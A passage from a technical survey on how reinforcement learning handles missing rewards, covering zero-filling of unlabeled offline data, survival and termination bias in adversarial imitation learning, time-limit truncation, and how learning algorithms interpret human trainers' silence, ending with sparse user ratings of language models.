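Yu and colleagues attribute the predictor's poor results to the direction of its errors. A fill value of zero is never too high, but a predictor can overestimate rewards, and training favors actions with high estimates. Suppose a hundred unlabeled actions are each worth 0.3, one is worth 0.5, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of a hundred such errors is typically about 0.5, so one of the poor actions will have an estimate of about 0.8. The agent will choose it over the best action, whose estimate is usually well below that.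 Pessimism about actions missing from the data doesn't prevent this, because the overestimated action is in the data.

A shortage of labels made these errors worse. On hopper with expert labels and medium unlabeled data, the predictor scored 51.7 with 10,000 labels and 96.7 with 20,000, while zero-filling scored 64.4 and 99.2. The quality of the labeled data also mattered. When the data came from a random policy, the predictor had seen hardly any good behavior and so had little basis for recognizing it. It scored only 47.5 with 20,000 labels, against 59.9 for zero-filling.

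Counting unlabeled data as failures can also harm a predictor's own training. In *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to imitate five expert recordings with the help of 1,000 unlabeled random ones. Their method learns to tell expert behavior from other behavior, then imitates the unlabeled transitions that look expert. During the first step, one version of the method treated every unlabeled transition as non-expert, while the other allowed for some of them being expert.

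With no expert recordings in the unlabeled set, the two versions scored about the same, at 69.6 and 68.7 averaged over four robots. With five added, the first version scored 68.3 and the second 74.7. Results varied widely between training runs, so this is only moderate evidence. It seems to conflict with the hopper result, where unlabeled expert data helped despite its zero rewards. A likely reason is that the zeros here affected which recordings the robot imitated, whereas CQL stays close to all of them.

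### Good behavior from wrong rewards

A pessimistic algorithm that can learn from a record in which 99% of the rewards are zero may not depend much on the rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by replacing every reward in a record with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents in all. The table shows results for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm. The half-cheetah is a two-legged running robot.

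| Record | Behavior in the record | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one medium policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Hoppers trained on the first dataset with any of the three kinds of wrong reward scored twice as high as the recorded behavior, and higher than a hopper trained with the true rewards. The hopper trained with zero rewards stayed upright for nearly all of an episode's 1,000 steps, while the recorded hopper fell after 457 on average.

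Li and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's pessimism and the way the recordings end. The recording stops when the hopper falls, so the algorithm has no data on what comes next. It assumes the worst and avoids actions that lead there. They call this a survival instinct, and they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing the recorded reward without ever leaving the situations in the record. If every reward is zero, all policies that stay within the record are equally good, so what the agent learns depends on the record. In the first hopper record, the longest runs also scored highest, so staying upright led to a good score.

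A small gridworld shows the same effect. The agent should reach a key and avoid lava, and the recordings stop early when it touches lava. It can stay at the key forever. An agent trained on any of the three wrong rewards walks to the key, because that is the only place where it never runs out of data. An agent that copies the recorded actions fails.

The effect disappears when the record contains many ways to survive. The second hopper record came from a variety of policies, some much better than others, and they could be told apart only by the true rewards. In the half-cheetah recordings, every run lasts 1,000 steps, good or bad, so there is no early ending to avoid, and the wrong rewards gave worse results than the recorded behavior. More varied data usually helps offline learning, but it can also make the choice of fill value more important.

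Li and colleagues used some knowledge of the true task. They deleted the transitions in which a robot falls, because otherwise falling would have counted as part of the record. They also chose the strength of the pessimism for each record and kind of reward by measuring true performance in separate trial runs, which a designer without access to the true reward couldn't do.

It is also unclear how much of Yu and colleagues' success the survival instinct explains, since they used CQL. On data from a medium-quality two-legged walker, CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards and 2.0 with zeros, which suggests that it lacks the survival instinct. But after Li and colleagues deleted the falls, CQL scored only 2.1 even with true rewards, so the deletion alone could explain the drop. On data from a medium-quality half-cheetah, which had no falls to delete, CQL scored 57.2 with true rewards and 43.2 with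 zeros. The score with zeros is close to the recorded behavior's 40.7, so CQL seems to have imitated that behavior.

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control in any offline experiment. For zero-filling, a designer would set the labeled rewards to zero as well and see how far the score falls. If it hardly falls, the agent is mostly copying the recorded behavior, including any that the designer doesn't want. Li and colleagues warn that new reward labels can't easily correct this.

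### Estimates with a penalty for uncertainty

A designer can keep the reward predictor but lower its estimates where it has little evidence. Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe and extend such a method, Provable Data Sharing, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works in three steps:

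1. Fit a reward model to the labeled transitions.
2. For each unlabeled transition, take the model's estimate and subtract a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty.
3. Fill in the result and run a pessimistic offline algorithm on the whole record.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) subtracts the penalty from the predicted reward and sets any negative result to 0. Suppose the model predicts 0.7 for two unlabeled transitions. The first resembles many labeled ones and has a penalty of 0.1, so its fill value is 0.6. The second resembles none of them and has a penalty of 0.9, so its fill value is 0. Zero-filling is the extreme case in which the penalty is always larger than the estimate. The penalty also reduces the overestimates that a plain predictor makes, since the largest errors tend to occur where the model is least certain.

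Hu and colleagues' method comes with a guarantee for tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features. Apart from constants and logarithms, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

√d × H/√N₁ + d × H²/√N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the amounts of labeled and unlabeled data and H = 1/(1 − γ). The two terms are equal when there is dH² times as much unlabeled data as labeled data. At γ = 0.99 this is 10,000 times d, so by this measure a designer needs far fewer labels than transitions. Lai and colleagues replace the linear functions with kernel functions, which can represent curved relationships. When their method is applied to the linear case, the second term improves by a factor of √d but worsens by a factor of √H.

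Provable Data Sharing applies pessimism twice, first to the rewards and then to the values it calculates from them. In *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that pessimism about the rewards is enough. Their method uses a lower bound for the reward but not for the Q-values or the transitions, which simplifies learning. They report that their method is guaranteed to improve with large amounts of unlabeled data, under weaker conditions than other methods need.

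Other recent work examines which transitions are worth labeling when a designer can label only a few. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) looks for the set of states whose labels lead to the best policy, and fills the remaining rewards with zero or the lowest reward. It also tests a harsher rule that sets the Q-value of an unlabeled state to zero. If no reward is negative, this treats the state as if it could never lead to any reward. In a maze, this rule would erase the value of every unlabeled step on the way to the goal, while filling in only the missing rewards with zero preserves that value.

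*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling* studies the same choice of labels but fills in the missing rewards with penalized estimates. Part of its error bound depends only on the recorded transitions, so labels can't reduce that part. They can only improve the reward model, so the method looks for labels that improve it where it matters most for the policy.

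## Imitation learning when the episode ends

Li and colleagues' hopping robots stayed upright because their recordings stopped at every fall. The end of an episode can also mislead an agent that learns by acting, because the return counts every later step as zero even though nobody measures a reward there.

If a designer wrote the rewards by hand, this zero is usually correct. A chess program gets no reward after the game, and the designer chose the other rewards with that in mind. In imitation learning, however, the rewards may come from a learned function, and zero on that function's scale need not match the value of having finished. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.5 per step forever gives a return of 50, and −0.5 per step gives −50, while ending the episode gives 0. The agent therefore learns to avoid ending the episode when the rewards are positive and to end it early when they are negative,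 regardless of what the expert did.

### Rewards from a classifier

Imitation learning trains an agent on recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a robot arm, without a reward from the task. The adversarial version adds a classifier, the discriminator. It takes single steps from both the expert's recordings and the agent's attempts, and estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. The agent's reward for a step usually rises with D. Training alternates between the classifier and the agent, so the classifier gets better at telling agent from expert while the agent's steps become more like the expert's. The best-known adversarial method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016.

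Three formulas for turning D into a reward are common:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative: ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Neutral: ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give more reward to more expert-like steps, but they set the zero point differently. With the positive formula, every further step raises the return, so the agent learns to prolong the episode, which is called survival bias. With the negative formula, every further step lowers the return, so the agent learns to end the episode sooner, which is called termination bias. Survival bias helps a robot that should stay on its feet, and termination bias helps one that should finish a job quickly.

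### The three-state loop

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) demonstrate survival bias with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert moves from the start to the middle to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent can also go back from the middle to the start. Suppose it does this once before finishing, making four moves in all.

The move from start to middle makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so an ideal classifier gives it D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never goes back, so that move has D = 0. With the positive formula, the three rewards are 0.301, 0.477 and 0.

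| Path | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77 |
| One loop, then the goal | 0.301 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.301 + 0.970 × 0.477 = 1.06 |
| Looping forever | 0.301/(1 − 0.99²) = 15.1 |

The paper's values, 0.3 and 0.477, are base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms would give 0.69 and 1.10, but the base doesn't affect the comparison, because changing it multiplies every reward by the same number and leaves zero unchanged.

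Training the classifier further is unlikely to break the loop. An agent that loops forever moves from start to middle half of the time, just as the expert does, so D for that move stays at 1/2 and the reward stays at 0.301. The agent never moves to the goal, so D for that move rises towards 1, but it would have to come within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1 for the move's reward to outweigh that of endless looping.

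Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) give a more general version in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They assume a perfect classifier that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent that copies the expert up to the last step, then alternates between wrong and right actions forever, gets at least as much discounted reward as the expert whenever γ is at least 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the alternation yields about 50 times as much reward as the last step.

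### A learned reward after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues address this problem by having the classifier also score the state after an episode ends. They include in the state a number that is 0 before the end and 1 after it. They then extend every finished episode, both the expert's and the agent's, with a step that stays in this end state. The end state earns a high reward if it is typical of the expert, as when only the expert finishes the task, and a low reward if it is typical of the agent, as when the agent keeps falling while the expert stays upright.

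In the three-state example, if the classifier gives the end state D = 1/2, each step there earns 0.301. The expert's path, which goes straight to the goal, now has the highest return at 30.28, compared with 29.98 for looping once first and 15.1 for looping forever.

One of the paper's experiments shows how much the zero contributed. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with a constant D of 0.5, so a simulated hopper received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. It reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a robot trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The hopper had learned only to delay its fall, which is a large part of the task.

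The same bias affected a simulated arm that had to reach for blocks or push them together. An agent with the positive formula and no end reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while the full algorithm learned quickly. However, the published algorithm also uses the neutral formula, so this comparison may not isolate the effect of the end reward.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) does isolate it, in a much larger experiment with more than 500,000 agents trained under randomly chosen settings. In five of the ten tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones went with better behavior. When the end state was left out, the positive formula did much better than the others on these tasks. Including the end state removed that advantage, so much of the formula's apparent success at imitation had come from the zero reward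 after episodes ended.

### Neutral rewards

Jena and colleagues object that a single end state cannot separate good endings from bad ones, since an agent that walks into lava enters the same state as one that reaches the goal. If most of the return comes from that state, the agent's return depends little on how it gets there. The remedy also requires changing the environment's software, which a designer may not control. Jena and colleagues propose leaving out the end reward and using the neutral formula.

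Their argument assumes a perfect classifier that pays +R for the expert's action and −R for any other. An agent that avoids the last step has to alternate between wrong and right actions, which from that point on gives

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ).

This is negative, while finishing earns R. Ending the episode with a wrong action instead earns −R. Copying the expert is therefore best.

This argument is weak because it assumes an agent that has already copied the expert perfectly up to the last step. An agent that chooses the expert's action less than half of the time earns a negative reward per step on average, so it does better by ending the episode at once. Similarly, a weak agent takes the unscored route when 0 is the midpoint of the scale. Kostrikov and colleagues had already raised this problem with the neutral formula, which the earlier method AIRL uses. Early in training, the classifier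 easily tells the agent's steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode early.

Jena and colleagues tested the formulas on five small gridworlds. In the first two, an episode ends only on success or at the time limit. In the other three, opening the wrong door or touching lava also ends it. The table shows success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

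| Reward | Empty room | Door and key | Four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, constant D = 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned end reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Episodes with the positive formula always ran to the time limit, as expected from survival bias. The neutral formula did best or tied for best everywhere, though its lead over the negative formula is modest given only 60 episodes. The learned end reward did worst where there were several ways to end. This fits the objection, but Jena and colleagues tested their own variant of the method with a different learning algorithm.

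The expert finishes quickly in all five tasks, so the experiment could not show what the neutral formula does when the agent should keep going. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang (2021) tested the neutral formula on simulated robots, most of which must stay on their feet. A score of 1 means expert performance.

| Task | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
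| Ant (four legs) | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Reaching arm | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

In the last two tasks, episodes never end early, and the three formulas do equally well. In the first three, a fall ends the episode, and the neutral formula fails as badly as the negative one. Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people thought. A simpler reading is that these tasks reward survival, so the bias helped. The learning algorithm also matters. On a two-legged walker, the neutral formula did poorly with one algorithm and very well with another.

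The two remedies also work together. When Orsini and colleagues included the end state, the neutral formula did best in every task whose demonstrations came from a trained agent, while the positive formula did best with human demonstrations.

### Episode length as a clue

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) describes two small tasks for checking whether an imitation program is biased toward prolonging or ending episodes. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two of the three GAIL implementations they tested matched the expert in the first task and did worse than random in the second. The third had the opposite bias.

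Removing the bias still leaves a problem when comparing methods. According to the documentation of the software library imitation, an agent in some popular test tasks needs to learn only one bit, the sign of the reward. If episodes end at failure, any positive reward is enough to teach the task. A learned end reward gives every algorithm equal access to the clue in how episodes end, but doesn't remove it. The library therefore recommends episodes of fixed length, and by default it stops with an error if a user trains GAIL on episodes of varying length.

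Researchers have not fully adopted this advice. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used fixed-length episodes for simulated robots but not for small arcade games, where they made performance much worse. The neutral and negative formulas did badly in the games, probably because mostly negative rewards taught the agents to end the games early. The researchers then used a language model and a version of Space Invaders to search for a better formula. The formula they found gives rewards between 0 and 1, so it never penalizes a further step. Survival bias may explain part of its success, but not all, since it also beat the positive formula.

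### Setting the value of the end directly

Imitation methods that learn Q-values without a separate reward function can also assign a value of zero to what follows the end of an episode. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) found this zero in one such method, IQ-Learn, and replaced it with r/(1 − γ), the return from receiving r forever. They set r to the highest reward for the expert's endings and the lowest for the agent's. In a toy task where a moving point had to reach a target without entering a zone that ended the episode, the agent succeeded reliably only with the new value.

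In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly fast between obstacles, with episodes ending at the goal or in a collision. They first set the end reward to the highest value, +2, for the expert and to −2 for the agent. Training was unstable because the drone received high rewards at the end of an episode even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle. They then lowered the expert's value to 0 and kept the agent's at −2.

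In the densest simulated forest, the drone then flew 40 meters on average, compared with 19 for LS-IQ. Kim and colleagues also calculated the end value directly instead of learning it step by step, so the new numbers alone may not explain all of the improvement. Kostrikov and colleagues had found direct calculation much less stable, which suggests that the better choice depends on the task.

### Episodes stopped by a clock

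A time limit can cause the same error even with hand-written rewards. Designers often stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps so that the agent encounters more varied situations. If the algorithm treats the stop as a true ending, it counts all the rewards the agent would have earned afterwards as zero.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step for a steady gait that it could keep up forever. At γ = 0.99, every state has a value of 100. If episodes stop after 300 steps and the algorithm sets the value of the state after the cutoff to zero, one update in 300 has a target of 1 instead of 100. The other updates use the lowered estimate in their own targets, so the value settles at about 75.

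Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, separate two cases, much as the right score for a language model's cut-off answer depends on whether the length limit belongs to the task. If the time limit is part of the task, zero is correct, but the agent needs to know how much time is left. A simulated hopper with this information learned to throw itself forward just before the end, since a fall no longer cost it anything. If the limit exists only for training, the algorithm should estimate the rest of the return from the last state:

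- at a true ending, target = r
- at any other step, including a time limit, target = r + γ × v(s′)

Here v(s′) is the current estimate of the return from the next state, s′. Q-learning already uses such an estimate at every ordinary step, and the correction also uses one at the last step before a time limit.

For example, suppose one corner of a small grid gives a reward of 50, the opposite corner gives 20, each move gives −1, and episodes stop after three steps. An agent that treats the stop as an ending always heads for the nearer corner. With the correction, it heads for the 50 corner from anywhere in the grid, even though most cells are more than three steps away. A hopper trained with the correction on episodes of a few hundred steps also learned to hop for at least a million steps.

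The correction also helps algorithms that store and reuse old experience. The states in which time runs out change as the agent's behavior changes, so the zeros stored for earlier timeouts become misleading. In a grid environment where storing more experience had badly slowed learning, the amount stored hardly mattered once the correction was applied.

The estimate v(s′) depends on data about what happens after s′. A time limit may end one episode in a state that another episode passes through, and the second episode then provides that data. If every episode stops on reaching a certain state, the algorithm never learns what follows, and v(s′) is a guess. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting positions when the time limit is short.

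### Telling an ending from a cut-off

For years, Gym, a widely used software interface that connects learning algorithms to simulated tasks, made this error easy. It returned a single signal called "done" whenever an episode needed a reset. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programs ignored it. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, correctly distinguished time limits from true endings in July 2022.

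Gym 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, replaced the single "done" signal with "terminated" for a true ending and "truncated" for a cut-off. An algorithm should leave out the estimate of future reward only when "terminated" is true. The developers rejected designs that would have let old programs run unchanged, because those programs would have kept ignoring the difference without warning.

The designer still has to decide whether an ending counts as termination or truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* treats an episode as truncated when a robot goes out of bounds, because the boundary is not part of the task. But if every episode stops at the boundary, there are no data on the states beyond it. If the estimated value of those states is too high, the robot could learn to leave the area.

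Sometimes it is a mistake to leave out the zero. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) examines agents that learn to reach goals by predicting which states they will visit later. An agent visits no more states after a fatal fall, and the standard method considers only the states before it. If an agent falls after ten steps, those steps carry less than 10% of the weight of an endless run at γ = 0.99, so a method that rescales them to 100% overestimates the agent's chances more than tenfold. *Arrive and Survive* restores the missing weight, which improved both survival and success in reaching goals. It counts episodes that reach the time limit without a failure as survived and leaves a better correction for them to future work.

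## Human trainers who say nothing

When a person watches an agent act and says nothing, the silence may carry information because the person could have spoken. This differs from the time after an episode has ended, when nobody gives a reward. No single fill value suits all trainers, because their silence can mean different things. Some dog trainers give a treat for every correct move and ignore mistakes, so silence means the dog was wrong. But a driving instructor may speak only when the learner makes a mistake, in which case silence means the learner is doing well.

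### Four ways to train a virtual dog

In 2014, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues asked volunteers to teach an animated dog to chase rats from a field (*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*). A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could then press one key to reward the dog, press another to punish it, or do nothing. The volunteers were students and members of dog-training forums. In the first study, 71 of the 126 participants trained at least one dog to the end, and in the second, 26 of 43 did.

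*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives a longer account and adds studies with paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. It sorts training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether they responded to more than half of the incorrect ones. The paid column combines three studies and excludes sessions in which the dog learned less than half of the task.

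| Strategy | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | usually reward | usually punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | usually reward | usually silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | usually silence | usually punishment | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | usually silence | usually silence | 3 | 10 |

Reward-focused training made up 55% of the volunteer sessions but only 11% of the paid ones. Recruitment probably explains much of the difference, since people with dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused in the first study. The paid participants also earned a bonus if the agent reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond more often. Changing the dog into a robot, or a snake into an arrow, made no significant difference, so the meaning of silence depended more on the trainer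 than on the agent's appearance.

### Silence as evidence

Loftin and colleagues' algorithm, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), treats every response, including silence, as evidence about which action the trainer wants, rather than converting feedback into a reward. For each of the 12 situations, it tracks the probability that each action is correct. Two rates describe the trainer: μ⁺, the chance of silence after a correct action, and μ⁻, the chance of silence after an incorrect one.

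Suppose the trainer stays silent after 80% of correct actions (μ⁺ = 0.8) and 10% of wrong ones (μ⁻ = 0.1), and so speaks up mostly to punish. If the dog runs left, silence is 8 times as likely when left is correct as when it is wrong. With four equally likely directions, silence therefore raises the probability that left is correct from 25% to 0.8/(0.8 + 3 × 0.1), or 73%. If the rates are reversed, silence lowers the probability to 4%. If the rates are equal, it stays at 25%, however often the trainer is silent.

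Trainers also make mistakes. If a trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, the chance of silence is

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct action
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after an incorrect action.

With ε = 5%, the odds in the example drop from 8:1 to about 5.7:1. In the volunteer studies, about 8.5% of the explicit feedback was wrong.

### Learning what a trainer's silence means

A designer rarely knows the two rates in advance, so Inferring SABL (I-SABL) estimates them during training. Once rewards and punishments have made the correct action clear in some situations, the algorithm can compare how often the trainer was silent after correct and incorrect actions there. It then uses those rates in situations where the trainer has said little.

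I-SABL begins with a random policy and treats all pairs of rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It repeats two steps until the policy stops changing:

1. Weight each pair of rates by how well it explains the feedback so far, assuming that the current policy is the one the trainer wants.
2. In each situation, choose the action with the highest value of α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences, where the three words stand for the number of times the action received each response.

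Apart from a shared factor, α is ln((1 − ε)/ε) and β is the weighted average of the log odds that silence provides in favor of "correct". The ratio β/α is therefore the value of one silence on a scale where a reward is +1 and a punishment is −1, and I-SABL in effect learns this fill value from the trainer's habits. If the algorithm were certain of the rates in the example, with ε = 5%, the value would be 1.73/2.94, or 0.59. It would be −0.59 if the rates were reversed and 0 if they were equal.

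This value adds up over repeated silences, whereas a fill value in an average does not. Suppose a punishment-focused trainer happens to reward a correct action once and then stays silent each time it is repeated. Every silence is further evidence that the action is correct, so SABL would assign that a higher probability. An algorithm that averages rewards and fills each silence with 0.5 would instead lower its estimate from 1 towards 0.5.

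Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two algorithms that do average the feedback, scoring a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1. One drops silent episodes and the other fills them with zero. The dog learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with dropping and 19% with zero-filling. The researchers had set both of SABL's rates to 0.1, which made it ignore silence too, so its advantage must have come from how it used the explicit feedback. For example, SABL counts only the last response to each action, so a trainer can correct a mistake.

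It makes sense that dropping and zero-filling give similar results, because both algorithms give untried actions a starting value of 0. If a trainer never punishes, a wrong action keeps that value under dropping and receives a reward of 0 under zero-filling. Either way, the agent can't distinguish an action that failed from one it has never tried.

The second study did isolate the value of silence, by comparing I-SABL with the version of SABL that ignores silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Most of these participants had experience with dogs and trained mainly by reward, so the gain would probably be smaller with balanced trainers.

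A simulation shows what happens when an algorithm assumes the wrong strategy. The agent had to work out which of 192 possible tasks a simulated trainer was teaching in a 15×15 grid. The table gives the average number of steps the agent needed. "Failed" means it did not learn the task in most runs.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, assumes balanced | SABL, assumes reward-focused | SABL, assumes punishment-focused |
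|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time when silence was informative, but the agent still learned. Interpreting silence as the opposite of what the trainer meant was much worse, because each unpunished mistake counted as a success. Estimating the rates avoided both problems with little downside. With the punishment-focused trainer, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit responses, because the trainer responded less often as the agent improved.

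### Telling trainers what silence will mean

A designer could instead tell trainers how the agent will interpret silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) with 26 volunteers, who watched recordings of the video game Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. The volunteers were silent 30% of the time on average.

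Everyone first rated two recordings without any instructions about silence. The researchers then told 13 people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that silence would mean it could have done better. Both groups then rated mirror images of the same recordings, so the moves were the same but looked new.

An agent then learned the game by Q-learning, using the ratings to adjust how often it chose each move. The simulated teacher approved only the moves of one winning policy. The table shows the agent's average score over 1,000 games on two boards.

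| Source of ratings | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence would count as approval made their ratings less useful, while telling them it would count as disapproval made little difference. People given no instructions did better than the simulated teacher, probably because they approved of more than one way to win.

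Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Treating silence as "good" worked best on both boards. It worked better than treating silence as "bad" even when the ratings came from people who expected silence to count as criticism.

This is weak evidence that people mean approval when they say nothing. The researchers also discarded the human ratings and marked every recorded move as good, which worked significantly better than marking every move as bad. The recorded play was better than random, so "good" was often the right label whatever the participants had in mind. If the recordings had come from a bad player, marking every move as bad might have worked better. Cederborg and colleagues call for tests in other tasks.

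### Praise that fades as the agent improves

SABL and I-SABL assume that a trainer's two rates stay the same, but trainers changed strategy between the first and second halves of 15% of the sessions in Loftin and colleagues' first study. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. One trainer said they allowed mistakes at first because the dog was new to the task, then punished mistakes once it had learned.

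MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether feedback depends on how the agent has been behaving. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells, and rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at 0. The dog's behavior was fixed in advance, and in the first two episodes it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third, every group saw the alright behavior, in which the dog avoided the forbidden cells but took a detour.

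Everyone saw the same first step in that third episode. The average rating was +9.8 among people who had earlier seen the bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 among those who had seen the good dog. People praised the step if it improved on the behavior they had seen before and criticized it otherwise.

This kind of feedback resembles an advantage more than a reward. As an agent learns to choose a good action nearly every time, the action's advantage approaches zero, because it is no better than what the agent already does. A trainer who responds to improvement will then stop praising the action.

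The meaning of silence can therefore reverse during training. Suppose a trainer is silent after 10% of correct actions and 90% of incorrect ones early on, but after 90% of correct actions and 10% of incorrect ones later. Silence is then 9 to 1 evidence of a mistake in the first period and 9 to 1 evidence of success in the second. If both periods contain the same number of correct actions and the same number of incorrect ones, an algorithm that pools them will estimate both rates at 50% and treat silence as uninformative.

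MacGlashan and colleagues propose the COACH algorithm, which uses the trainer's feedback directly as the advantage in a policy gradient update. Silence counts as an advantage of zero, which amounts to dropping it. This is correct if silence means the agent did about as well as usual. It works less well for a trainer who ignores mistakes, because an ignored mistake stays as likely as before until the agent tries something better and earns praise.

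An algorithm that averages rewards can go wrong even when the trainer responds. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then trained it to move towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and got a single reward. That reward was smaller than the earlier total, so the estimate for staying fell and the robot drove forward. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. One of the researchers used it to teach the robot five behaviors in under two minutes each, though a trainer who knows the algorithm may get better results than other people.

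### Most users of language models rate nothing

The volunteers in these studies had agreed to give feedback, while people who use a language model usually just want an answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined about 36,000 turns of conversation between Google programmers and a chat assistant, and found that 0.6% of the turns had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. *UXBench* (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 conversations, along with more than 10,000 repeated requests and nearly 5,000 rephrased ones.

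The few people who leave ratings are not a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, cautions that ratings may over-represent both very helpful and very problematic replies. Some of the worst replies may still go unrated. In tests described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), some participants who faced a potentially harmful reply skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the buttons were only for voting.

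Silence is also much weaker evidence when nearly everyone is silent. Suppose users rate 1% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. Silence then follows 99% of good replies and 95% of bad ones, so it favors "good" by only 1.04 to 1. A designer who records silence as a success or a failure is assigning a definite score based on almost no evidence.

The response rates are hard to estimate, too. Suppose 1,000 replies receive 20 likes and 40 dislikes. If users rate good and bad replies equally often, a third of the replies are good. But the counts would be the same if 80% were good and users liked 2.5% of the good replies and disliked 20% of the bad ones. I-SABL can distinguish these cases because one trainer responds repeatedly to the same 12 situations, each with one correct action, whereas a language model's users mostly ask different questions.

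*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports a simulation of biased ratings on a public dataset, with GPT-4 scores as a stand-in for true quality. The average rating was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that grouped conversations by topic was still wrong by 22 to 33 points when it had little prior information about response rates. Giving the model rough values for how often users leave likes and how heavily dislikes outnumber them reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

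Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating both values from the feedback itself, but this needs care. In the example above, dislikes outnumber likes by 2 to 1 under both explanations, but trainers are equally willing to rate good and bad replies in the first case and eight times as willing to rate bad replies as good ones in the second.

### When no reaction counts as zero

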